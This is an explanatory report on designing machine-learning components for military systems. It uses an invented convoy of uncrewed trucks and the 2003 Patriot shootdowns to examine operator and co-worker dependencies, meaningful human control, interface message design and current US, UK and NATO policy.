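# Designing machine-learning functions to work with operators, co-workers and other systems in military settings

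## What a learned component must do to work with people and other systems

A machine-learning function, or learned component, is a software component whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of writing it as rules. Armed forces use, or want to use, these components to find vehicles in satellite images, translate intercepted speech, predict which engines will need repair and steer vehicles without a driver.

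Engineers often build a learned component by supervised learning. People label a large set of examples, a training program adjusts the component's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs mostly match the labels, and engineers test the result on examples they held back from training. *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026), a guide for NATO commanders, gives the example of a classifier that separates enemy tanks from friendly trucks in satellite images.

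In a military system, a learned component can score well on held-out test images and still fail all the people and machines that work with it. Somebody has to supervise the component or act on its output, other people may work within reach of the equipment it steers, and other machines take its output as their input.

### Interoperability in military usage

Interoperability has a narrow and a wide sense in military use, and the glossary of the US Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) defines both. In the narrow sense, two pieces of communications equipment are interoperable when they or their users can exchange information or services directly and satisfactorily. In the wide sense, interoperability is the ability to act together coherently, effectively and efficiently towards an objective. NATO's *Interoperability* (2023) uses the wide sense and adds that allies do not necessarily need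 the same equipment.

*DoDI 8330.01* (2022), a US Department of Defense instruction on information technology, gives the fullest official definition of interoperability. It counts forces, units or systems as interoperable when they can provide data, information, supplies and services to one another, accept them from one another, and use them to work together effectively. *Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024) quotes an older US definition, from a 2010 publication, that mentions only services but also requires working together effectively. That requirement matters most here, because two systems that exchange messages flawlessly but then act at cross purposes do not meet the definition.

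NATO divides the idea into technical, procedural and human sides. Deni, MacLeod and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO*, illustrate them with things that can go wrong:

- On the technical side, French observers might send Spanish gunners enemy positions in a format the gunners cannot use, and the shells miss or hit friendly troops.
- On the procedural side, allies might disagree about who can authorise a strike, so that one goes ahead improperly or someone blocks it who should not.
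- On the human side, soldiers might lack the English or French to pass on something urgent, or might not know whether a subordinate may question an order.

Some accounts, Posey and Stenzel's among them, count information (data formats, standards, shared vocabulary) as a fourth side.

Strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. Deni and colleagues note that liaison officers and shared experience reduce the friction caused by technical gaps. A learned component has no liaison officer, so the display, the training course and the interface document have to reduce that friction instead. The same article reports that NATO has an interoperability scale from 0 (not at all) to 3 (fully integrated) but, after decades of effort, still has no common tool or data format for measuring where its forces stand on it. This is a warning for anyone who writes "shall be interoperable" into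 a contract.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, ordinary interoperability testing concerns interfaces, and AI elsewhere in the system has little effect on it. The guidebook makes an exception for AI that controls the content or timing of critical exchanges. This exception is broad, because the output of a detector, translator or target tracker is the content being exchanged.

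### Operators, co-workers and other machines

In this invented example, four uncrewed supply trucks travel along a dirt road with a dozen soldiers walking alongside. Each truck carries cameras and a learned detector that gives every object on or beside the road a label, such as person, vehicle, rock or vegetation. A route planner, built by a different company, uses the labels to set the truck's path and speed. One operator supervises all four trucks from a screen and has a stop button for each.

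An operator is a person who directs, supervises or takes advice from the component. The operator here sees the labels as coloured boxes over live video, has taken a course on the system and can overrule it. The soldiers are co-workers, people who share the task or the space with the component but do not control it. They have no screen and know only what they have learned about the detector from a short briefing and from watching the trucks move.

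The route planner has even less information about the scene. It receives a label, a position and perhaps a confidence score, but no picture to check them against.

A mandatory US requirement on force protection covers people in the soldiers' position, because it extends to "other personnel" whom a system may harm. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, AI will probably make little difference to testing against this requirement. That seems doubtful for a truck whose braking depends on a label from a learned component.

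### Why learned components are harder to fit than rule-based ones

Suppose the trucks instead had a rule-based detector that counts anything taller than 40 centimetres and within two metres of the lane as an obstacle. The rule is crude, and the trucks would stop for bushes, but the planner's engineers can read it, the operator can learn it in a minute, and a sergeant can turn it into an order to stay upright near the trucks. The Department of Defense guidebook calls rule-based AI "just software" for test purposes. Such a detector has the usual problems of software, but it adds no new difficulty in getting from the component's specification to the system's.

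Nobody can specify the learned detector in this way. Its developers can state the task (label people as people) and a required score, but the detector turns pixels into a label using parameters, hundreds of millions of them in some vision models, that generally have no straightforward meaning. The closest thing to a full specification of "person" is the set of labelled pictures. If almost none of those pictures show someone kneeling under a rain poncho, that gap will not appear in the interface document.

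Large rule-based programs also become too complex for anyone to understand fully, so in practice they differ from learned components partly in degree. But an engineer can trace such a program's wrong output to particular lines of code and correct them, while the detector company has to collect new pictures, label them and train again. This difference gives some support to the claim in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Interoperability is the Human and Digital Foundation of NATO's Military Power* (2026), made without figures, that retrofitting interoperability is slower and more expensive than designing it in.

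The next difficulty is predicting where a learned component will make errors. An aircraft has a performance envelope, a range of heights, speeds and weather within which its behaviour changes gradually, and engineers know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where similar trouble will occur. Errors tend to be more common in conditions missing from the training data, which for military components may include war. Chochtoulas and colleagues point out that the most relevant data are often classified or subject to national restrictions, so developers train many models on peacetime or test-range data.

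An average error rate can hide how errors cluster. Suppose the truck detector mislabels 1 per cent of objects overall. Its error rate is 0.5 per cent in clear air, where 95 per cent of the objects appear, and 10.5 per cent in dust, where the rest appear (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1.0). More than half of the errors therefore happen in dust. The dust is also likely to reach several trucks at about the same time, so an operator who could have handled occasional mistakes gets many close together.

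Keeping the trucks out of dust would prevent only some failures. The Department of Defense guidebook also describes intermittent failures under normal conditions, which happen because a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output. Testers may be unable to reproduce such a failure because they cannot recreate the input exactly.

Finally, a learned component changes over time. Chochtoulas and colleagues distinguish frozen AI, whose parameters developers fix before release, from adaptive AI, which keeps adjusting in service. Frozen components are easier to certify, but developers eventually retrain them too. For example, a classifier trained mostly on fourth-generation fighter aircraft performs worse as air forces adopt fifth-generation ones, and so needs retraining.

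To an operator, a retrained component is effectively a new one, even though its name hasn't changed. A programmer who edits a rule can tell everyone which rule changed, but retraining changes a great many parameters at once. Even the developers have to test the new version to learn how its behavior differs, and it may mislabel objects that the old version labeled correctly.

### Mental models, reliance and supervision

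People cope with machines they do not fully understand by forming a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the machine works and when it fails. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* explains that these models let team members anticipate what will happen next and what their colleagues will need. The operator and the soldiers could form an accurate mental model of the rule-based detector with almost no effort. They have to build their model of the learned detector from experience, most of which comes from clear days.

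Retraining the system then makes people's mental model of it out of date. In the National Academies' *AI Transparency and Explainability* (2022), the same committee expects that training people to keep accurate mental models of systems that learn will become increasingly difficult. It wants displays and explanations to make up for the shortfall, but whether they can needs to be tested.

The words used to describe a system can also shape people's mental model of it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling AI systems "teammates" because the word may mislead and disappoint users. The National Academies committee keeps the word because it draws attention to coordination, but denies that it implies equal ability or authority. The committee may well be right about designers, but Shneiderman's objection is stronger for the soldiers on the road, because anyone who thinks of the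 truck as a teammate will assume it can see as well as a human teammate.

Reliance means acting on the component's output. It is appropriate when people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. An operator who distrusts the detector but has no time to check it still relies on it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject correct outputs. The Department of Defense guidebook describes both as well studied and adds that people vary greatly, both from one another and over time. A designer therefore cannot simply try to increase or decrease trust. The operator needs a way to tell, when each label appears, whether to accept or reject it.

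How much an operator can do about a wrong output depends on the form of control. With a *human in the loop*, the system proposes each action and carries it out only if the person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so the action goes ahead if the person does nothing.

The trucks run under supervision because the operator could not properly consider every decision on the road. If each truck passes six objects a minute that call for a decision, four trucks would generate 24 approval requests a minute, or one every two and a half seconds, and the operator would soon be approving by reflex. Requiring approval is probably safer for rare and weighty actions.

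The National Academies committee cites a NATO working group that set five conditions for meaningful control: freedom of choice, a means of affecting the system's behaviour, time to use it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system and its surroundings will do. A supervisor with a stop button and orders that permit its use has the first two. The other three depend on the whole design, and they must hold in difficult conditions. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, human monitoring must remain effective under heavy workload, fatigue or boredom.

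### One wrong label

It has rained, and a soldier in a poncho is kneeling at the edge of the road to fix a boot. The detector on the leading truck, which is 25 metres away and moving at 15 kilometres an hour, labels the soldier "vegetation".

The route planner receives a valid message that labels a person as vegetation. It would slow the truck to walking pace and keep three metres clear of a person, but for vegetation it holds its speed and lets branches brush the side. The planner does what its specification requires, and each company could show that its product passed the interface test, so the two products are interoperable in the narrow sense that they exchange valid messages.

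The screen sounds an alert when a person is close to a truck's path, but the label does not indicate a person, so the operator gets no alert. At this speed the truck covers the 25 metres in six seconds, while an operator who looks at each of the four video feeds for three seconds in turn leaves any one feed unwatched for nine seconds. An operator who is looking at the right feed sees a green box around a greenish shape, after a morning in which nearly every box was correct. These conditions can lead to automation bias, because the evidence against the label is on the screen but nothing prompts the operator to weigh it.

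The soldier never learns about the label and sees only a truck approaching at a steady speed. On every previous day the trucks slowed down for people, usually at about 15 metres, so a truck that has not slowed at 20 metres looks normal. The first sign of the error is that the truck does not brake, and by then it is less than four seconds away.

Retraining the detector to label doubtful shapes "person" more readily would also increase false alarms. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar problem in a hypothetical chemical-agent detector. If its developers get credit only for catching attacks, training increases false alarms, possibly until the device is unusable. In the convoy, the planner would halt the trucks for wet bushes, and the operator would get an alert for each halt and start to dismiss the alerts. After seeing the trucks repeatedly brake for bushes, the soldiers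 would no longer be able to tell from the braking whether a truck had detected them.

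## Working out who depends on the component, and for what

The kneeling soldier in the convoy depended on the detector at least as much as the operator did, but only the operator had a screen, a training course and a stop button. A designer can find gaps like this before anyone builds the trucks by writing down who relies on whom for each part of the job. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a method for doing this, developed for people working with robots. The method focuses on interdependence, the ways parties to a shared task rely on one another. Some dependencies are required. For example, the route planner has no camera, so it cannot steer around anything until it receives a label. Other dependencies are opportunistic. The planner can choose a speed without the operator, but an operator who knows the road might choose a better one.

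### Interdependence analysis, step by step

The method's main tool is a table. The designer first splits the job into parts, and keeps splitting them until they can state what someone or something must sense, know and be able to do for each part. For example, "Deliver the supplies" is far too large a part, but "Recognise a person near the lane" is about right.

Next, the designer lists every party that could do each part of the work or help with it, and gives each a colour. For the performer, the party doing the work, green means that it can do the work alone, yellow that it can do so but not with complete reliability, orange that it can contribute but needs help, and red that it cannot do the work. For a helper, green means that its help would save effort, yellow that it would improve reliability, orange that the work requires it, and red that the party cannot help. If the performer is orange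 and every helper is red, the design provides no way to get that part done. If the performer and a helper are both yellow, the designer can choose whether to include the help, because the team could manage without it but would make more errors.

The last step turns the dependencies worth supporting into requirements, of which Johnson and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Observability: the others can see the relevant parts of a party's status, and what it knows about the task and the surroundings.
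- Predictability: a party's actions are regular enough for the others to plan around them.
- Directability: a party can influence what another does, through warnings and advice as well as commands.

For the supply trucks, a shortened table with words in place of colours might look like this.

| Part of the task | Who can do it | Who could help | What the parties would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a person near the lane | Detector, less reliably in dust or with odd shapes | Operator, if looking at the right feed | Operator can observe which feed has a doubtful label |
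| Choose speed and clearance | Planner, if the label is right | Operator, who may know the road | Planner can observe how doubtful the label is; operator can direct a lower speed limit |
| Realise that a truck will not slow down | Soldier, from about 15 metres | Truck, with a signal | Soldier can observe the signal and predict the truck's next move |
| Halt the truck | Operator, who may be looking elsewhere | Soldier, who is nearest but has no control | Soldier can direct the truck to stop |

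The bottom row is the worst because the truck needs only six seconds to reach the soldier, and the only party able to halt it may not look at its video for nine. The soldier is the only person certain to be nearby, but the soldier's cell is red in the existing design.

To turn that row into a requirement, the designer must work out how much room the truck has to stop. At 15 kilometres an hour, it covers about 4.2 metres a second. The soldier has no reason to worry until the truck passes the 15-metre mark without slowing. If the soldier takes 1.5 seconds to notice this and react, the truck travels another 6.3 metres and is then 8.7 metres away. A requirement could therefore read: "Any soldier within 30 metres of a truck can halt it without the operator's help. A fully loaded truck moving at 15 kilometres an hour on wet dirt stops within 8 metres of travel after the soldier's first action."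 Testers would try this with soldiers in gloves, standing and kneeling, who have had only the standard briefing.

The row above it is harder. A warning that depends on the detector will fail in the dangerous case, when the detector does not recognise the soldier as a person. A lamp that lights when the planner is treating an object as a person, early enough to be seen at 20 metres, would give the soldier 1.2 seconds more. But it would stay dark in the dangerous case, and a soldier bent over a boot will not notice a lamp that fails to light. A better requirement does not depend on the detector: "A truck sounds its horn at 20 metres for any object taller than 40 centimetres within two metres of the lane, whatever its label, unless the truck is already slowing." This borrows the crude rule from the rule-based detector. The horn will sound for many bushes, and near an enemy a commander may forbid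 it altogether. The row is then still unsolved, and somebody has to decide whether soldiers may walk there at all.

Johnson and colleagues also ask designers to check how each change affects the rest of the table. For example, the soldiers' stop control creates new dependencies. The trucks behind need a signal that the lead truck has halted, and the operator must be able to see who stopped it and why. An enemy who picks up a lost control could also use it to hold the convoy in place.

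### Fixed levels of automation

The older way to divide work between people and machines is to choose a level of automation. The best-known scale, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything and ignoring the person. Levels 5 and 6 roughly match human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control, respectively. At level 6, the person has a limited time to object before the computer acts.

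A level of automation is easy to write into a contract, a training course or an order, and a commander can remember it under fire. Knowing only the level, a designer can also predict some of a proposed system's problems. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments and found that higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and lowered workload, but left people worse at taking over when the automation failed. The decline in takeover performance was greatest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

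A single level of autonomy leaves out too much. The convoy might be at level 6, but it would be at the same level with or without a horn, a speed limit or a stop control for the soldiers. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by giving separate levels to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Their version still describes one person and one machine, so it leaves out the soldier on the road. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defense secretary, recommended that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy to think about such systems.

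Interdependence analysis also has drawbacks. A table with thirty parts and five parties has 150 cells, and somebody has to judge each one. For learned components, "yellow" also covers too much. The truck detector is much less accurate in dust than in clear air, and a single yellow cell doesn't show the difference. The designer has to split the row by conditions, but can only use conditions that somebody has thought to test. It seems sensible to use a level to decide who has authority to act, and the table to work out what everyone needs in order to use that authority.

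This work may still be necessary when a machine is more capable, although people often hope otherwise. Johnson and several co-authors tested a closely related idea in an experiment published in 2012, in which people and a software agent fetched coloured blocks from simulated rooms in a set order. The researchers raised the agent's autonomy in steps without adding matching support for coordination. The people had less to do, but they found it harder to tell what the agent was doing, and greater autonomy did not reliably improve the team's performance. The researchers concluded that more autonomy calls for more attention to collaboration. Because the task was a simple game, the result supports the direction of the effect but is little guide to its size in a convoy.

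Evidence that the full method helps comes mainly from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In it, 26 teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot through three disaster-response tasks. Johnson and colleagues used the method to prepare, and their team came first. The result is encouraging, but the team was also full of expert roboticists, and nobody tested how the same team would have done without the table.

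### What official texts require

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds every part of the department that develops, buys, tests or uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its clause on interfaces comes close to the three requirements of coactive design. An interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

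The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and procedures. They must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limitations in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. A separate clause calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but doesn't specify who those personnel are.

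The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't cover the supply trucks, however dangerous they may be to the people beside them. Its interface clause also mentions only trained operators, so a team could follow it exactly and build an excellent screen for them without providing anything for the soldiers.

This text may already be out of date, or may soon be. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, but anyone relying on the 2023 wording should check for a newer version first.

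The direction of the update is also uncertain. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the memorandum speeds up AI adoption and reverses several of the previous administration's oversight requirements. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions without replacing them. CSIS wants a wider change that would count the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that view, the interface clause could apply to a detector several steps away from any missile.

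British policy is much broader in scope. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers target recognition, logistics planning and language models in personnel offices, so a British version of the convoy would fall under it. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table separates the two for the points that matter most here.

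| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| People | Identify everyone who interacts with the system or feels its effects, and assess the impact on each group | Fit explanations to each group's needs |
| Understanding | Analyse each group's interactions to decide how much it needs to understand | Give each group a way to reach that understanding, and tell it that the system contains AI |
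| Use | Define the operating conditions and tell operators and risk owners; assess the impact of every mode and level of autonomy | Where AI advises an operator, identify other sources of information |
| Other machines | Consider failures that could spread from one system to another | Understand how the AI behaves within the wider set of systems |

The compulsory half of the first two rows comes close to requiring an interdependence analysis, although the policy does not prescribe a method. Its examples of groups to consider include operators, civilians and allied forces. The policy also makes a nominated person in each major defence organisation responsible for ensuring that all staff who work with AI have suitable qualifications and experience.

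Even the compulsory parts of the policy allow some flexibility. The cover note calls the policy in many respects an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet, and tells teams that cannot comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A team that departs from a requirement must assess and manage the added risk. The ministry promises to review the policy at least every two years, so the November 2024 version was due for review by November 2026 and may also have a later edition.

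The law firm Burges Salmon, summarising a ministry handbook, tells suppliers that technical performance alone is not enough and that they should show how they considered human needs and limitations during development.

On 14 January 2026, NATO's Science and Technology Organization released a research group's report on meaningful human control. According to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*, the group treats control as a property of people, machines and organisations together, and as something that needs attention throughout a system's life. The report offers 17 approaches, ranging from technical design to measures for situational awareness and training. These are advisory unless a nation or a contract requires a programme to adopt them. The report is probably most useful as a source of options once a table has shown where control is missing.

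### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system whose software tracks objects on radar, classifies them and, in automatic mode, can launch missiles by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it destroyed two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. Between these two incidents, the pilot of a US F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

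Patriot's automation classified each track as a kind of threat using rules that engineers had written about speed, height and flight path. The shootdowns are evidence about what happens when people depend on automated classification and nobody has worked out what they need from it, but they are not evidence about machine learning, because Patriot's automation didn't use it.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a small error rate is dangerous. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real attacks. The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack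 but were a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would mean changing software, displays and training together.

An interdependence table for the battery would start with the crew and the classification software. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and in that time they needed to know which criteria the track had met and which friendly aircraft could also meet them. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered many missiles found around the world and not just those Iraq might have. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and had not taught them to spot false alarms.

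John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot in its early years and returned after the war to study the crews' part in the accidents. By Hawley's account, operational tests had shown long before 2003 that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but later software did not adequately fix the problem and operator training did not include the warning. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley blames automation that designers introduced without enough thought for what it left people to do. He also blames training that relied on routine drills and put inexperienced crews in charge of a system that needed expert supervision. Nobody had the job of passing the testers' knowledge to the operators, so the operators could not predict the software's errors as the testers could.

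The crews also depended on the rest of the force for information about what was in the sky. A friendly aircraft that looks like a missile on one radar may be easy to recognise for someone who has followed it since take-off. The Defense Science Board found that the links between systems, and the ability to match tracks from different sensors, fell far short of what the forces had planned. The battery that hit the Tornado was still waiting for some of its communications equipment. The crews' dependence on these links belongs in the table before anyone chooses a format for them.

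The aircrew were also co-workers of the battery, in the same sense as the soldiers beside the trucks. They relied on an identification transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft as friendly by replying to a coded signal from the ground. Designers had provided for this dependency but not for its failure. The British inquiry thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the crew's knowledge. A missile would not have replied either, so the battery could not use the missing reply to tell the two apart. The Defense Science Board added that this kind of identification had also performed poorly in exercises, so its failure in war should not have been a surprise. The F-16 pilot had a related problem, because he was warned that a radar had locked on but had no quick way to tell its operators to stop.

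The F/A-18 case adds a dependency between a commander and a launcher. As Paul Scharre tells it in *Army of None* (2018), the crew had kept the launchers on standby as a precaution while the system was in automatic mode. When a ballistic missile seemed to be approaching, the commander ordered the launchers brought to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The order removed the last obstacle to automatic firing, and the missiles launched without anyone ordering a launch. The launchers carried out the command correctly, but the people giving it could not predict its effect.

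Such a table is easy to fill in after an accident, and nobody has shown that Patriot's designers would have found every row beforehand. The Defense Science Board also thought a chain of failures had probably caused the shootdowns, so it is hard to say that any single repair would have saved an aircraft. Still, none of these dependencies required unusual foresight to find, and tests or exercises had already exposed two of them.

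All these dependencies would remain with a learned classifier, and the crew's dependence on the software would be harder to manage because there would be no written criteria that an inquiry could find fault with or that engineers could narrow.

The current US directive would cover part of this. Its requirement that an interface show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's applies directly to the "ready" order, and its training clause applies to the test results that never reached the crews. Many uses of a system like Patriot would probably avoid the directive's special review by senior officials, because it exempts supervised weapons that defend occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks, but both clauses would still apply. Neither clause covers what the Tornado's crew needed to know. UK Ministry of Defence policy would require the project to consider that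 crew, because it covers everyone a system affects.

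## Connecting the component to other machines

The Patriot crews of 2003 needed information from other systems, but the links meant to carry it fell far short of plan. Even where a link exists, the engineers at each end have to agree on the format of the messages, what the terms in them mean, and how each machine behaves, including when messages arrive late or stop. Renner (2012) compared message specifications for the research organisation MITRE and found that they differed in how they represented values, how they defined codes and categories, and how receiving software should interpret the values. Most of these differences concern meaning, so an automatic format check will not find them.

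### Format, meaning and behaviour

The format defines which fields a message contains and how software turns them into bits. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) describes a British standard for connecting sensors to software that combines their reports. SAPIENT messages are binary, and nothing in a continuous stream marks where one ends and the next begins. Each message therefore starts with its own length, as a four-byte number with the least significant byte first. If the truck detector followed this rule but the route planner read the bytes in the opposite order, the planner would take a 200-byte message for one of about 3.4 billion bytes and wait for the rest of it. Mistakes like this are easy to find because almost nothing works until somebody fixes them.

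Errors of meaning can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose the people who labelled the detector's training pictures counted fallen tree trunks as "vegetation", while the planner's engineers took the word to mean leaves and twigs. The planner lets vegetation brush the side of the truck, so it steers the truck into a trunk even though the detector's message was valid. A written definition would probably be enough to prevent this with a rule-based detector, but with a learned one the definition also has to match how the labellers used the label, so the interface document should include their instructions and some borderline pictures. SAPIENT comes with a list of object classes, but the list is not a binding part of the standard, so two sensors that conform to the standard can use the same label for different things.

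A single time field can have two meanings. The US defence company Anduril defines one field in its Lattice software as the time when an object first became known to the sender. If the sender leaves the field empty, Lattice fills in the time it first received the report. The difference hardly matters on a fast link, but if a report arrives three seconds late, a truck moving at 15 kilometres an hour has already travelled 12.5 metres.

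An agreement on behaviour covers how often messages come, how old they may be and what each machine does when something fails. In SAPIENT, a sensor that cannot connect tries again every 10 seconds, and one that gets no reply to its opening message within 30 seconds closes the connection and starts over. These intervals seem reasonable for sensors guarding a fixed site but may be too long for a moving vehicle, since a truck at about 15 km/h would travel about 42 metres in 10 seconds.

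The convoy needs stricter rules. The detector might have to send at least ten messages a second, including a "nothing found" message when the road is empty, because otherwise the planner cannot distinguish an empty road from a broken detector. After half a second without a message, the planner would slow the truck to walking pace, and after two seconds it would stop the truck. A frozen camera is harder to detect, because the detector would keep labelling the same picture and its messages would still arrive on time. The planner therefore also needs to receive the time the camera took the picture.

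### A sample message

This is a message the detector might send, with the wrong label, about the soldier kneeling in a poncho. A real message would also include a confidence value, which raises its own problems.

| Field | Example | What the two companies have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Message number | 48213 | Rises by one each time, so a gap means a lost message |
| Source | Truck 1, front cameras | Each camera pair has a permanent name |
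| Capture time | 09:14:07.32 | When the cameras took the picture; all clocks follow one time server |
| Label | Vegetation | Comes from label list 3; the planner treats any unknown label as a person |
| Position | 25.0 m ahead, 1.6 m to the right | Nearest point of the object, measured from the middle of the front bumper at capture time |
| Height | 0.9 m | Measured by comparing the two cameras' pictures, without using the label |
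| Model version | Detector 2.4.1 | Identifies one exact set of parameters |
| Conditions for valid use | Daylight, visibility over 100 m, speed under 20 km/h | The range in which testers measured the detector's error rate |
| Conditions met | Yes | Separate sensors check this; "no" or "unknown" makes the planner slow to walking pace |
| Use before | 09:14:07.82 | The planner discards the message after this time |

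The capture time lets the planner correct for delay. If the message arrives 0.4 seconds after the picture, the truck has moved about 1.7 metres and the object is now 23.3 metres ahead. The planner's engineers could not safely make this correction without agreed definitions of the time and the position.

The two fields on conditions would help in dust, where the detector makes errors far more often. They would not help the kneeling soldier, because the air is clear, the truck is slow and every condition is met. Separate sensors can measure visibility, but only a correct label would reveal that somebody is kneeling there. Adding "no people in ponchos" to the conditions would be accurate, but the truck could not check it.

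The requirement to sound a horn for any tall object near the lane, whatever its label, depends on receiving the height and position of everything the cameras find. If the detector company later stopped sending messages about vegetation to save bandwidth, the planner would steer much as before, but the horn would no longer sound for the soldier labelled as vegetation. The interface document should therefore record what each field means and which safety functions use it.

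Some of this information could be sent only once. When a SAPIENT sensor connects, it registers and declares what it can detect, what errors to expect and how its performance changes between modes. Later messages can then be shorter, which matters on a crowded radio link. After trials at a NATO exercise, SAPIENT also switched from a text format to a binary one to shorten messages, cutting their size by about 60 per cent. If details are sent only at registration, however, an investigator who later finds a single recorded message needs the matching registration to interpret it. For the trucks, it seems sensible to send the conditions at registration and to repeat the model version and the "conditions met" field in every message.

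### The US Air Force's autonomy architecture

The US Air Force faces the convoy's problem on a larger scale. Its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters, and it wants to buy the aircraft and the software that flies their missions from different companies. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is a government-owned design that sets out how the aircraft and software fit together. The Air Force released it to the public in July 2026, as ExecutiveGov reported.

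A-GRA divides the aircraft's onboard software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies flight autonomy, which keeps the aircraft flying safely and is closely tied to the safety-critical software. Mission autonomy decides how the aircraft carries out an assigned task, and it can come from a different company. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, commander of the Air Force unit that experiments with these aircraft, calls mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat".

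When a person orders a CCA to take off, the mission autonomy directs the flight autonomy to perform the take-off. If a fighter pilot later assigns an area to patrol, the mission autonomy turns this into a series of manoeuvres and sends the commands for them across the interface to the flight autonomy. To plan, the mission autonomy also needs to receive the aircraft's position and whatever its sensors have found. The US Air Force overview page *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* cites a flight of more than four hours in which General Atomics' YFQ-42A carried out a ground operator's commands. The flight tested the exchange of data between the aircraft's mission systems and Sidekick, a mission autonomy program from Collins Aerospace.

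According to the US Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, the separation allows rapid updates to mission software without any effect on airworthiness. The US Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), an earlier briefing, claims only that A-GRA minimises the effect. The weaker claim is easier to believe, but even the stronger one would cover only part of what people near the aircraft care about, because airworthiness concerns whether the aircraft itself is safe to fly, while the mission autonomy chooses where it flies in relation to everyone else. In the trucks, the equivalent of flight autonomy is the software that works the brakes and steering, which could perform perfectly even if the planner sent the truck straight at a soldier.

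A-GRA can build on the Air Force's existing Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), a set of standard messages that machines use to exchange orders, status and information about the situation. The US Air Force's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)* lists autonomy among the kinds of architecture that draw on it. Roughly speaking, A-GRA sets the boundary between the parts, and UCI provides common messages for them to exchange across it.

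The US Air Force's *open-arsenal/uci* (2026), which holds version 2.5 of the UCI standard, defines messages in one document and patterns of interaction in another. But UCI lets each programme choose which messages to adopt and how to encode and transmit them. Two systems could both use UCI and still fail to exchange anything, because they encode the messages differently or have adopted different ones. A contract that requires only "UCI compliance" leaves these choices open.

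The US Air Force's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)* describes a companion architecture to A-GRA that has absorbed Open Mission Systems, an older standard for sensors and other mission equipment. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Open Mission Systems/Universal Command and Control Interface* states that the older standard does not guarantee "plug and play". It offers "Plug and Talk", and engineers still have to fit the parts into a system.

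The laboratory gives the example of adding automatic target recognition to an aircraft that already follows the standard. The new software receives images, video and tracks from three sensors and sends out tracks of the objects it has identified. The sensors and the software that controls the aircraft need no changes, but even in this favourable example, the user interface and the software that monitors the system's health have to be adjusted.

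The older standard also lets a company keep its product's inner workings secret if it documents the external interfaces and the computing resources the product needs. This probably encourages more companies to take part. But a buyer of a learned component who receives only the interface document knows nothing about the training pictures or the labelling instructions, and would have to ask for them in the contract.

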